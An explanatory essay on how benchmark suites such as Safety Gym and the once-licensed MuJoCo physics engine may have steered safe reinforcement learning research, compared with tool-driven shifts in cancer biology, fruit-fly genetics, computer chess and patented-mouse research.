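# How proprietary simulators and benchmark suites shaped research on safe reinforcement learning

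## Reinforcement learning, simulators and the problem of safe exploration

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a score, and gradually comes to favour actions that score well. Safe reinforcement learning studies how a program can learn this way without doing harm. Researchers in the field run most of their experiments in simulated worlds, and they share a fairly small number of these. The best known is Safety Gym, which the company OpenAI released in 2019. According to *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, established the common tasks on which researchers compare their methods. Both depend on MuJoCo, a program that computes how simulated bodies move, and many users had to pay for it until 2021.

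### A robot, a goal and some obstacles

In one example of reinforcement learning, a small wheeled robot has to reach a marked spot on a cluttered floor. The program that controls the robot is the agent. Everything else is the environment, including the floor, the obstacles and the robot's own body. At each step the agent receives an observation (how far away the nearest obstacles are, which way the goal lies) and picks an action (how hard to drive each wheel). The environment then returns a new observation and a number called the reward, which might be a small bonus for getting closer to the goal and a larger one for arriving. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually written π, and in current work it is usually a neural network. One run of, say, 1,000 steps is an episode, after which the robot starts again from a new position.

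An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so at first the robot lurches about. The learning method checks which actions led to high reward and adjusts the network so that those actions become more likely. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course on the subject, defines the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward of an episode:

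J_r(π) = E(r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T)

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r_T is the reward at the last, and E is the average over all possible episodes, since both the starting position and the actions can involve chance. The formula doesn't include the obstacles, so a well-trained robot will go through them if that is the quickest route to the goal.

### Why the practice happens in simulation

Learning of this kind takes a huge amount of practice. In the 2019 paper that introduced Safety Gym, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained their two simpler robots for ten million steps each and a four-legged one for a hundred million. Tomilin and colleagues used 500 million steps per run. They normally did ten runs per experiment, each from a different random starting number (a seed), to see how much results vary by chance. A real robot that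 acted ten times a second would need about nineteen months of non-stop driving to complete one 500-million-step run, and it would often hit things in the early months.

A simulator, or physics engine, is software that computes how bodies move and collide, so an agent can practise without a real robot. This removes both difficulties. MuJoCo often runs much faster than real time (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021, *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics*), and a simulated crash does no physical damage.

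Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding harmful actions while still learning by trial and error. OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the *Safety Gym* suite gives the example of a factory robot arm learning to assemble widgets. The arm might begin by flailing at random and could hit someone standing nearby. Even if the trained arm never hits anyone, the problem is not solved if it hit people while learning. In a simulator, the arm can flail indefinitely without hurting anyone. This is convenient but awkward for safety research, because researchers are studying how to prevent harm in a setting where no harm can occur.

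Ray and colleagues acknowledged that agents train mostly or entirely in simulation, "where safety concerns are minimal". They justified their work by predicting that good simulators will be too hard to build for some tasks, especially those that involve dealing with people, so training will move into the real world and methods for safe exploration will be badly needed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that most applications of RL were still "merely simulations" that took no account of safety. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) repeated the prediction in nearly the same words four years after Ray and colleagues made it. So far, the field has mostly worked on a simulated stand-in for the problem, though the prediction may still come true.

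Nothing in a simulator can get hurt, so harm exists there only where a programmer has defined it. In some Safety Gym tasks, for example, driving into a circle on the floor counts as unsafe but hitting a vase carries no penalty. Whoever writes the environment makes these decisions for everyone who uses it unmodified. This is the main reason to suspect that software could have an unusual influence on safe reinforcement learning.

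### Safety as a limit on cost

Gu and colleagues list some of the ways researchers have defined a safe agent. Under one definition, people label the states of the world as safe or unsafe, and a safe agent never enters an unsafe one. Under another, a safe agent acts as people want it to. Under a third, a safe agent can always return to any state it has visited, so none of its mistakes is permanent.

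The definition that came to dominate experiments uses a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an environment, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action. The constrained kind adds a second signal, the cost, which records unsafe events separately from the reward, and puts a limit on it:

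maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_c(π) is the same sort of average as J_r(π), with costs in place of rewards, and d is the cost threshold. The goal is to find the policy that collects the most reward among those whose average cost per episode is at most d.

Suppose the wheeled robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a danger zone and 0 otherwise. Ray and colleagues set the threshold d to 25 in their experiments, with episodes of 1,000 steps. The robot then counts as safe if it averages 25 or fewer steps per episode in danger zones, even if it spends 250 steps there in one episode and none in the other nine. A threshold of zero rules this out, because these costs are never negative and can average zero only if the robot practically never enters a danger zone. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this stricter threshold in its experiments.

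The obvious alternative to a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward. OpenAI explains the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. In a CMDP, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the learning method raises the fine until the car meets that rate. The designer no longer has to guess the right fine, but still has to decide which events to count and how many to accept.

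The limit in a paper's theory can differ slightly from the limit in its experiments. Many papers state the formula with discounting, which means that later costs count for slightly less than earlier ones. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, note that many tasks nonetheless set the threshold on the undiscounted sum. Tomilin and colleagues define their limit with discounting but measure it without.

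This mathematics predates the test suites. Ray and colleagues credit it to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, which deals with controllers that have several aims at once, such as short delays and high throughput in a queue. The name was already in use by 1996, when *On constrained Markov decision processes*, published in an operations research journal, examined a defect of limits on averages. In some cases, the only optimal policy under such a limit violates Bellman's principle of optimality, the rule that the rest of an optimal plan should itself be optimal from whatever state has been reached.

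### The layers of software

An experiment in safe RL runs on several programs, one on top of another.

The lowest layer of a simulator is its physics engine. MuJoCo, which Todorov, Erez and Tassa (2012) presented, takes a description of a robot and its surroundings and calculates the forces and movements from moment to moment. Accuracy is important because, as Tassa and colleagues point out, simulators from gaming and cinema sometimes take shortcuts with the physics, and a program trained to get a high score can quickly find and exploit the errors.

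MuJoCo's core is written in the programming language C, but RL researchers mostly write Python, so they need a wrapper, which is software that lets Python programs use a simulator written in C. The wrapper in *dm_control* (2020) gives Python programs full access to MuJoCo. Safety Gym uses a different wrapper, mujoco-py.

A common interface sits above the wrapper and gives every environment the same set of commands. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) defined two main ones. "Reset" starts an episode. "Step" carries out one action and returns the new observation, the reward, a flag for whether the episode has ended, and a slot for extra information. They deliberately specified only the environment, so that people could use any learning method for the agent. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, the paper on Gym's maintained successor, call Gym the de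 facto standard of its decade. Gym had no separate place for a cost, so Ray and colleagues kept the standard "step" command and put the cost in the slot for extra information.

The benchmark suite comes next, a fixed set of environments with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare learning methods. Ray and colleagues complained that papers on safe exploration before their suite had used different environments and evaluations, which made the methods hard to compare. A suite solves this only if it stays the same, so Brockman and colleagues promised to give an environment a new version number whenever they changed it. The learning method is at the top, and it is usually what a new paper contributes.

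Problems with a physics engine affect every benchmark suite built on it. A fee for the engine is in effect a fee for every suite that needs it, and a slow wrapper slows everything that runs through it. Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022) admit in *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* that Python wrappers had long held back the engine's raw speed.

The main dates are these:

- 2012: Todorov and colleagues present MuJoCo.
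- June 2016: OpenAI describes Gym, whose simulated robot tasks run on MuJoCo.
- November 2019: OpenAI releases Safety Gym.
- October 2021: DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announces that it has bought MuJoCo and makes it free to use.
- May 2022: DeepMind publishes MuJoCo's complete source code.
- 2023: Ji and colleagues present Safety-Gymnasium, which extends Safety Gym and does without mujoco-py.
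- 2026: Tomilin and colleagues (June) and Lim and Yoo (November) present versions of these tasks that run on graphics processors.

### Three versions of the claim

These tools may have steered the field, but it is hard to say how far. The strong version of the claim is that researchers studied some safety problems and neglected others because of the tools they had. On this view, they worked on robots that steer around marked zones because a suite full of such robots was available, and a suite about irreversible mistakes, for example, would have led to different research.

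A more modest claim is that researchers would have worked on cost limits anyway, but that the tools affected which methods ranked highest and which laboratories could take part. A group that could not afford the licence or the computing time could not run the experiments that reviewers expected.

The sceptical version is that the tools merely followed existing interests. OpenAI built what researchers already wanted, and they used it for that reason. (A mixture is possible too. A suite might follow existing interests when it first appears and then hold people to them for years after they would otherwise have moved on.)

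The order of events partly supports scepticism about Safety Gym's influence. The CMDP is twenty years older than the suite, and Ray and colleagues cite six papers from 2017 to 2019 that had already tackled exploration under constraints. But they also list a range of rival definitions of safety, and OpenAI conceded at the time that the field had reached no consensus on the right one. If those rivals kept their share of the research after 2019, the suite probably changed little. If they dwindled while work on the suite's own tasks grew, the case for a strong influence improves, although the rivals might also have faded because they were harder to combine with neural networks.

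The removal of MuJoCo's licence fee in 2021 is closer to a natural experiment, because access to the engine changed suddenly. If the fee had kept researchers away from certain problems, the mix of topics should have shifted afterwards. If new laboratories began working on the same topics, that would better fit the weaker claim that the fee limited who could do the research. No visible change would fit the sceptical view that the fee made little difference.

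Problems that had no standard simulator could also provide evidence. Researchers who cared enough about such a problem could write their own simulator, as they did before 2019, and if many did, the lack of a suite was no great barrier. If a problem was neglected for years and then attracted many papers as soon as someone released an environment for it, that would be good evidence that the lack of a suite had held research back. The modest version of the claim can be tested more directly, by running the same methods on a second suite, or under a second scoring rule, and checking whether the ranking changes. A changed ranking would show that the tools affect the reputation of methods, but it would not show whether they affect the choice of problems.

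Some researchers themselves say that the available environments have limited work on safe RL. Lim and Yoo study massively parallel training, in which many copies of an environment run at once in short bursts, so the safety cost of a whole episode has to be estimated from fragments. They write that the training side of this problem has gone unstudied, in part because the available tasks are too short for it to arise. This directly supports the strong version, though the neglected question is about how to train agents, not about a kind of harm. Ji and colleagues make the broader claim that a lack of dedicated simulators impedes safe RL research in general. Both papers introduce new environments, however, so both teams have some reason to believe that the lack of such tools was holding the field back.

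## How tools, and access to them, steer research in other sciences

Older cases from biology and early artificial intelligence (AI) let researchers follow a field for decades after it adopted a tool. Sociologists and historians have reconstructed some of these cases from interviews and archives. Their accounts explain well how a tool can steer research, but they are weak evidence of how much it does. Economists have tried to measure the effect by studying what happened when a tool suddenly became cheaper.

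### What makes a problem doable

In the mid-1980s the sociologist Joan Fujimura interviewed and observed cancer researchers in the United States to find out why so many had switched to the same approach within a few years. She explained the switch using the idea of a doable problem, which she set out in *Constructing Doable Problems in Cancer Research* (1987). In *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988), she wrote that the problems that attracted researchers met three conditions: scientists knew how to run the experiments, their laboratories already had the equipment and skills or could get them fairly easily, and the results would satisfy an audience that mattered, such as a funding agency.

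The list includes importance only so far as the audience cares about it. Everyone in a field may agree that a question is important and still leave it alone, because no technique can answer it or because the answer would take too long. One tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders would turn down anyone who warned them not to expect progress within five years. A senior investigator said that new assistant professors need preliminary data to win a first grant, so they start with something quick and cheap and avoid the fundamental problems.

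Tools steer research by changing how hard it is to make a problem doable. Biologists once separated pieces of DNA by weight in a centrifuge, which took unusual manual skill, and few of them tried. Then standard equipment for electrophoresis (which sorts the pieces by pulling them through a gel with an electric current) came onto the market, and experiments that needed this step flourished without biologists having to find them more interesting than before.

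### How cancer became a disease of DNA

Before the mid-1970s, specialists in hormones, viruses, chemicals, radiation and the immune system did cancer research, and none of them could test a theory of cancer at the molecular level. In 1973 molecular biologists combined DNA from two very different species. By 1977 they could copy genes in bacteria and sequence them fairly quickly, though only experts could do this well at that stage.

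Over the next few years the experts turned their skills into manuals and products that other people could use. By 1982 Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre of molecular biology, had published a manual of procedures. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order. The first machine for making short pieces of DNA went on sale in 1981, and seven more reliable ones had followed by 1984. Walter Gilbert, who helped invent a method for reading DNA, described a student with no experience of sequencing who worked out about 1,000 bases in seven months.

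The oncogene theory holds that certain normal genes, present in every cell, can turn into genes that cause cancer. Fujimura calls the theory and the techniques used with it a standardized package. Cancer researchers needed the theory to choose which genes to study and to interpret the results, and the techniques to carry out the steps in between. One researcher told her that his work was identifying a protein, cloning its gene and then sequencing the gene. He said there was always money for sequencing, though it might not solve the cancer problem.

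The theory's supporters worked hard to spread it. J. Michael Bishop, one of their leaders, published a review in 1983 that proposed experiments linking oncogenes to evolution, normal growth and epidemiology. Laboratories gave away their probes, pieces of DNA used to locate a particular gene. One group had a technician making and mailing probes full time, until it gave its stock to a national collection that charged only for upkeep and shipping.

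Different groups took up the package for different reasons. Tumour virologists had spent years on viruses that caused cancer in laboratory animals but had few results that applied to human patients, and their funding was shrinking. Molecular biologists wanted a way to study human cancer. The director of the National Cancer Institute found that he could explain oncogenes to Congress, whereas "molecular genetics" would have bored its members. Students wanted results that they could publish soon. Fujimura thinks the approach spread so fast because one package suited all these people with little change. By 1984, researchers were joining mainly because so many others had.

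The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported 54 oncogene projects in 1983, at $5.5 million, and 648 in 1987, at $103.2 million. Some of that growth may be relabelling, since 1983 was the first year in which the agency had a category for oncogenes. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research, an older category, also rose about twelvefold between 1977 and 1987, from $16.3 million to $194.4 million. Other approaches lost ground. The cancer institute's director said in 1983 that with a flat budget some other work would have to go, and that chemotherapy research had already shrunk by about 30 percent in six years. (He gave scientific reasons for that cut, and the six years began before oncogenes were in fashion.)

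This account explains in detail how a package can bring a field together, but it has no comparison group. We cannot observe what would have happened in the 1970s with cheap sequencing and no oncogene theory. The virologists also had good reason to leave their old subject regardless of the tools available. Fujimura leaves open whether such packages explain other bandwagons.

### The fruit fly

*The Right Tools for the Job* (Clarke and Fujimura, 1992) collects studies of research tools from across the life sciences. Its list of tools includes materials, models, funds and working arrangements as well as instruments. Clarke and Fujimura hold that scientists have to construct the right tool for a job, and sometimes construct the wrong one. Researchers adjust the tool to the problem and the problem to the tool. If so, it may be hopeless to ask which came first, and more useful to ask what each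 looked like before and after the adjustment.

The fruit fly is the best-known example. Thomas Hunt Morgan and his students were at the centre of American fly research from 1910 to 1940. In *Lords of the Fly* (1994), Robert Kohler treats the fly as laboratory equipment that Morgan's group built.

Flies adapt easily to life in a laboratory, and Morgan's group bred enough of them to turn up many mutants, including some with odd eyes or wings. By crossing the mutants and counting how often offspring inherited two traits together, his students worked out the order of the genes along a chromosome. Each gene they placed became a reference point for placing the next, so the work kept leading to more of the same. Calvin Bridges, a former bottle washer in the laboratory, was especially good at it. In Caltech's *The Thomas Hunt Morgan*, his colleague Alfred Sturtevant admits that Bridges found many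 more mutants than everyone else.

Mapping works best with uniform animals, because stray genetic differences make the counts less reliable. Morgan's students inbred their flies to create "standard" ones, and set up an exchange network that spread the flies and their methods around the world. Newcomers to genetics could start with ready-made animals and methods, both of which suited mapping better than they suited other research.

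Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, draws on later historians to argue that the fruit fly helped make the study of how traits pass from parents to offspring the dominant branch of biology. As a result, biologists neglected embryology, the study of how an egg becomes an animal. Interest in the fly declined once mapping had become routine, but it recovered when geneticists brought wild varieties into the laboratory and began to study whole populations.

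Kohler calls material practices the "controlling factor" in the rapid growth of one such project, Theodosius Dobzhansky's work on the family trees of wild flies. A review of the book on the blog Disputed Science, under the placeholder title *new post for testing expand function 18* (2008), objects that he overstates his case for this project. It also points out that a history of tools can help explain why scientists chose their topics and how fast they worked, but not how they settled disputes about the results. The fly's convenience did not make the maps of its chromosomes wrong, but biologists learned a lot about some things and much less about others.

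### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

AI researchers have compared chess to the fruit fly since the 1960s, meaning that it was a simple system for studying something complicated. Ensmenger argues that chess also resembles the fruit fly in having narrowed the field that adopted it.

Chess was an appealing subject for research. Alan Turing and Claude Shannon, two founders of computer science, both enjoyed it, and educated people took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. It also had a written notation, a large stock of recorded games, a tournament circuit and a numerical rating system. In a 1950 paper, Shannon proposed two ways for a computer to play. It could search every line of play to a fixed depth, or search only a few promising ones, as a strong human player does. He preferred the selective method but worked out only the exhaustive one in detail.

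The exhaustive method uses an algorithm called minimax. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those and so on, and gives each final position a score, with high numbers good for White. It then works backwards, assuming that White always picks the highest score available and Black the lowest. Suppose White has two moves. After the first, Black can reach positions scored 3 or −5, and after the second, positions scored 1 or 0. Black would choose −5 after the first move and 0 after the second, so White should play the second, even though the first could lead to the highest score.

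Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and its parts could be improved separately. A commercial version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Minimax also played better on faster computers, so its users could report progress each year without a new idea, and tournaments and ratings measured that progress. After a minimax program won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, researchers almost completely abandoned the selective approach.

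In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell justified work on chess as a way to simulate human thinking, but tournaments rewarded programs for winning, whether or not they played as humans do. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, while studies of human players found that they rarely looked more than a move or two ahead. John McCarthy, another founder of AI, complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had bred flies for racing, in which case "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

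Ensmenger blames the way minimax came to define the game more than chess itself, and suggests that another game, particularly Go, might have led the field in a different direction. Go has too many possible moves for plain minimax, and when he wrote, the best programs played like advanced amateurs. In 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to help it beat a leading professional, a victory that the Computer History Museum presents as a sign of a new paradigm in AI. AlphaGo's win fits the idea that different tests reward different methods, but it doesn't show that Go would have brought neural networks forward by decades. Neural networks had already succeeded at recognising images and speech, and the computers of the 1970s were far too slow to train a system like AlphaGo. Research on language also made little progress in the years when chess flourished, perhaps because chess drew researchers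 away or perhaps because language was too hard at the time.

### What happened when patented mice became cheap

When the price of one tool changes suddenly and the prices of similar tools do not, researchers can compare the tools to get a better idea of what would have happened without the change. This happened with genetically engineered mice in the late 1990s.

Biologists had three main ways to engineer a mouse. The knock-out method deletes a gene. The Onco method inserts one that makes the animal prone to cancer or another disease. The Cre-lox method turns off a gene in a chosen tissue. Patents covered all three, but the University of Utah never enforced its patent on knock-out mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled the other two methods and demanded a licence, yearly reports on the research, limits on sharing mice with colleagues and part of the revenue from any commercial product.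 A laboratory could try to build its own mouse, but this took 18 months or more and might still infringe the patents. The NIH persuaded DuPont to let academics use the mice under a simple, free licence, in July 1998 for Cre-lox and in July 1999 for Onco.

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, used these agreements as a natural experiment. They took 2,171 mice, each with a published article that first described it, and collected some 432,000 later citations of those articles up to 2006. (Researchers who use a mouse normally cite the article that introduced it.) The agreements covered 130 of the mice, 28 of them Cre-lox and 102 Onco. The other 2,041, nearly all knock-out mice, served as the comparison group. In simplified form, the model is:

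log C_jt = γ_j + β_t + δ_a + Ψ · Post_jt

C_jt is the expected number of citations of article j in year t. The terms γ_j, β_t and δ_a control for the popularity of the mouse, the calendar year and the age of the article. Post is 1 for Cre-lox and Onco articles from the second year after an agreement, when it has had time to affect publications, and 0 otherwise. Ψ therefore measures the change in citations of these articles relative to the comparison group. The estimate is 0.264, which means the agreements multiplied citations by e^0.264, or about 1.30.

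Researchers used the mice roughly 30 percent more. The effect grew from 22 percent in the first three years of that period to 43 percent later on. Most of the increase came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had not cited the mouse before rose by 38 percent, compared with 13 percent for those who had, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The gap was similar for institutions, at 27 percent for those that had not cited the mouse before and 13 percent for those that had.

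To measure the direction of research, Murray and colleagues counted the keywords that a database attached to each citing article. The number of keywords that had never appeared with a given mouse rose by 26 percent, while the number of familiar ones did not increase. In the final version, published under the same title, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) add that researchers created no fewer new mice afterwards, although economists often worry that weaker patents discourage invention.

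In the theory behind the study, access could affect the direction of research as well as its volume. Academics choose their own projects, so the obvious next step in a line of research may go untried if the person in a position to take it prefers other work. That person wants to take the step with probability α. If not, and if the materials are open to outsiders, someone from a neighbouring line steps in with probability φ. Openness therefore raises the chance that anybody tries the step from α to α + (1 − α)φ. With α = 0.5 and φ = 0.4, the chance rises from 50 to 70 percent. The model also assumes that researchers who follow their own tastes are more likely to start an entirely new line.

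The agreements affected research with Cre-lox and Onco mice differently. Before the agreements, researchers had trouble getting Cre-lox mice at all. They could already get Onco mice from an independent repository, and their main worry was DuPont's claim on later applications. After the agreements, citations of Cre-lox mice rose by 120 percent in basic-research journals and did not change in applied journals. Citations of Onco mice rose by 57 percent in applied journals and did not clearly change in basic-research journals. The kind of restriction seems to have determined which research was missing, though the Cre-lox figure is imprecise because it is based on only 28 mice.

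*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), a summary for general readers from the American Economic Association, concludes that the patents clearly limited the scope of inquiry. That may be a slight overstatement, because a keyword counts as new if it is new to work with that mouse, even if the researcher or other scientists had used it before. A lifelong kidney specialist who began using a Cre-lox mouse would add a new keyword without having changed problems. Some newcomers may also have dropped another mouse to use this one. The study gives strong evidence that access changed who used the tool and what they used it for, but weaker evidence that anyone took up a question they would otherwise have left alone.

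### Satellite images and a games accessory

Abhishek Nagaraj, Esther Shears and Mathijs de Vaan came closer to measuring which problems researchers choose in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (2020). They studied how making satellite images cheaper and easier to share affected research, using the Landsat satellites, which have photographed the Earth's surface since 1972. They matched about 24,000 publications, by more than 34,000 authors, to almost 3,000 places. A place identifies a research problem better than a keyword does, because a study of one region's forests can't replace a study of another's.

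Better access increased both the amount and the quality of research with the images. It helped scientists in developing countries and at lower-ranked institutions most. The newcomers tended to study neglected regions close to home, and they introduced new topics. The range of problems widened, apparently in large part because different people were choosing them. A field's topics could shift in this way even if none of its established members changed their minds.

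Florenta Teodoridis's *Understanding Team Knowledge Production* (2018) examines how a fall in the price of equipment affected the make-up of research teams. It therefore bears more on who does the work, and with whom, than on which problems they choose. Microsoft launched the Kinect, a motion sensor for its games console, in 2010, and researchers soon found that it could do cheaply what had previously taken expensive apparatus and specialist knowledge. Like the electrophoresis kit, the Kinect came with expertise built in, so a buyer no longer had to spend years acquiring it or find a collaborator who had.

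In each of the three studies, an outside event changed the terms of access, much as DeepMind's purchase of MuJoCo did in 2021. None of the studies involves a tool that also defines success, as a tournament does in chess.

### When tools follow the problems

Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997), a history of the detectors used in particle physics, gives reasons to doubt that instruments control a science. Galison describes one tradition of instrument-making that produced pictures of single events, in cloud chambers and later bubble chambers, and another that used electronic counters to gather statistics on many events. Physicists in each tradition passed on their own skills over decades, while theories changed.

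Galison argues that theory, experiment and instrument-making in physics each develop with some independence. Major changes in one seldom coincide with changes in the others, so he compares them to rows of bricks whose joints don't line up. Physicists can adopt a new detector without changing their questions, or work on a new theory with old detectors. The three groups still have to cooperate, which they do in what he calls trading zones, where they agree on limited exchanges without agreeing on their wider meaning. If safe RL resembles physics in this respect, its theorists could keep their own agenda whatever simulator the experimenters use.

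The cases above are also consistent with the sceptical view that tools follow existing interests. Simon and Newell wanted to study human thought before chess programs played well. Tumour virologists were already studying cancer genes in viruses when the new techniques let them look for similar genes in normal cells. Even a sudden fall in price doesn't rule this view out, since people may seek out a tool because they already know what they want to do with it.

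But that explanation fits the start of these stories better than what came later. Computer chess researchers did not set out to abandon the simulation of human thought, but they had done so within about fifteen years. Morgan's students chose flies for good reasons, but the flies they standardised for mapping were then poorly suited to studying natural variation. By this later stage, a tool is hard to give up because people have trained students on it and published results that only make sense in comparison with others from the same tool.

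### Signs to look for

These mechanisms leave different traces, and a field's publications should show some of them:

- If price kept people out, a price cut should bring in new authors and institutions, above all poorer ones, while users of similar tools whose price did not change show no such jump. New topics should come mainly from the newcomers. In the mouse study the effect was still growing after several years, so a count made soon after the change would miss much of it.
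- If a ready-made package draws people in, its use should take off when the manuals, materials and standard procedures appear, which may be years after the original discovery. Papers should start to follow the same sequence of steps. Rival approaches should lose funds and students while their questions are still open.
- If a tool has reshaped the problem, researchers will have made it more uniform over time, and studies that need the missing variety should become rare. They should return when someone puts the variety back, as geneticists did with wild flies.
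- If a scoring rule is doing the steering, scores should climb steadily while progress on the original aim stalls. Methods that do badly in the contest should vanish quickly, including those that people had valued for other reasons.
- If tools merely follow existing interests, the topic should already be growing before the tool appears. Researchers should modify the tool freely, build their own where it falls short and drop it when their interests change. Those who adopt it should go on working on the topics they had before.

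The last of these requires data from before the tool arrived, preferably on the same researchers. Without such data, a large number of papers about one kind of problem fits nearly every explanation on the list.

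## The price and licence of MuJoCo, and its release as free software

A biologist who rejected DuPont's terms for its mice needed 18 months or more to build a substitute, whereas a robotics researcher who couldn't pay for MuJoCo could download a free physics engine the same afternoon. MuJoCo's fee is therefore less likely than the mouse patents to have steered research, unless the free engines were much worse or other researchers mostly wanted to see results from MuJoCo.

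### What MuJoCo does

MuJoCo is short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact". Todorov and colleagues began writing the engine in 2009 at the University of Washington, because they found existing engines inadequate for their research on controlling bodies with many joints. A typical control program simulates a movement, changes it slightly, simulates it again, and keeps whichever version works better. It may do this many thousands of times, so the engine must be fast. The engine must also be accurate, or the program may select movements that work only because of errors in the simulation. Reinforcement learning later required the same speed and accuracy.

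Physics engines of that period for robotics and biomechanics described a body by its joints, so an arm with six hinges needed six angles. Engines for computer games described each of the arm's six segments separately, with three numbers for position and three for orientation, then imposed 30 constraints on those 36 numbers to hold the hinges together. Small errors in imposing the constraints can make the simulation of a complicated robot inaccurate or unstable.

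Game engines were better at contact, though. Robotics engines either left it out or put an imaginary spring and damper between, say, a foot and the floor. A hard floor needs a very stiff spring, and a very stiff spring needs tiny time steps, or the foot flies off. A game engine instead works out, at each step, which contact forces will keep the bodies from passing through each other. For one contact without friction, the conditions are:

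f ≥ 0, v ≥ 0, f · v = 0

Here f is the force of the floor on the foot, and v is the speed at which the foot leaves the floor after the step. The third condition means that the floor can push or the foot can leave, but not both. Even without friction, one contact gives two cases to consider and ten give 1,024. The general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly.

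MuJoCo describes bodies by their joints, as robotics engines did, and computes contact forces by optimisation, as game engines did. It replaces the strict either-or condition with a convex optimisation problem, in which a method that keeps improving its answer can't get stuck at a solution that is only better than those nearby. The drawback is that contacts are slightly soft, so a foot can sink a little into the floor. Because the solution is unique, the engine can also calculate the forces behind a recorded movement, which helps people who study how humans and animals move.

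Todorov and colleagues reported in 2012 that a 12-core machine could do about 400,000 of these calculations a second for a humanoid with 18 degrees of freedom and six points of contact. In *Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints*, Todorov reports that one calculation for a more complicated humanoid took 0.1 milliseconds on a single core. The simulation stayed stable with steps of 10 milliseconds, so it ran 100 times faster than real time. At that rate, the training run that would take a real robot nineteen months needs about six days of physics simulation on one core, plus the time for learning.

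### How it compared with free engines

Much of the evidence that MuJoCo was better than other engines comes from its developers. They compared it with four others and found it the fastest and most accurate for simulating robots, though the others did well on game scenes and on large numbers of unconnected objects.

Körber, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning*, had no business or financial ties to any of the developers. They tested MuJoCo against three open-source simulators: Gazebo, Webots and PyBullet, a Python version of the Bullet engine. In one task, a robot arm with a three-fingered gripper stacked small cylinders. In the other, 216 tightly packed spheres fell to the floor and spread out. They measured speed as simulated seconds per real second, and they lengthened the time step until the arm began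 to fail, which they defined as leaving a cylinder more than a centimetre out of place. These are the results on a mobile workstation:

| Simulator | Speed, arm (1 ms steps) | Speed, spheres (1 ms steps) | Longest step at which the arm succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gazebo | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1 ms |
| MuJoCo | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3 ms |
| Webots | 1.7 | 1.2 | 48 ms |
| PyBullet | 0.8 | 1.3 | 7 ms |

With equal time steps, MuJoCo simulated the arm three and a half times as fast as PyBullet, its closest free rival in RL research. But PyBullet worked with longer steps, and speed rose roughly in proportion to step length. At the longest step that worked for each, MuJoCo would run at about eight times real time and PyBullet at nearly six. The PyBullet figure is slightly generous because it assumes a 7-millisecond step, and PyBullet also failed once at 4 milliseconds. Webots was much faster than both by this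 measure, and MuJoCo was the slowest of the four simulators with the spheres.

Körber and colleagues acknowledged that they were not experts in any of these programs. According to MuJoCo's manual, a badly designed model can make the engine look slow, and an experienced user would probably have got better results from it. Still, most people who choose a simulator are not experts either. MuJoCo was a good engine with an advantage on robots, but a laboratory that had to use a free one could do much the same work.

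### What the licence cost and what it allowed

Before DeepMind bought MuJoCo, its developer was a company called Roboti LLC. It supplied the engine as a finished program without the source code, and the program needed a key file to run. In the manual's simplest example, the first thing the code does is load the key. The main terms were as follows:

| User | Terms |
|---|---|
| Anyone trying it out | Free for 30 days |
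| Student | Free for a year at a time, for personal and class work |
| Institution | At least $3,000 a year |
| Anyone who wanted to run it in a Docker container | Academic licence only |

The student licence was still new in 2017. The institutional price comes second-hand from researchers at Cardiff University, whom TechTalks' *What MuJoCo’s acquisition means for DeepMind’s AI & robotics research* quotes as calling it "often unaffordable for many small research teams". The institutional price is a minimum, but Roboti sold more than one kind of licence, so a researcher working alone may have paid less.

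An institutional licence would have cost a laboratory with a professor, a postdoctoral researcher and four students at least $3,000 a year, which is $500 per person, or $9,000 over a three-year grant. If the laboratory had bought its first licence in June 2016, when OpenAI published its paper on Gym, and renewed every June at the same price, it would have paid at least $18,000 in six payments before MuJoCo became free. The students could have had free licences, but these were for personal and class work and may not have covered a funded project. The professor and the postdoc would have had no free option after the first month.

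TechTalks points out that licence fees are a very small part of the cost of training AI for robots, citing Dactyl, a robotic hand that OpenAI trained on about 30,000 processor cores. That is true of OpenAI, but $3,000 a year could be a substantial expense for a group with one workstation. With an annual fee, unlike a one-off purchase, a laboratory can no longer rerun its own experiments once its grant runs out and the licence lapses. The Cardiff researchers seem to have had something like this in mind, since they thought the fee hardest to afford when a long-term project depended on the engine.

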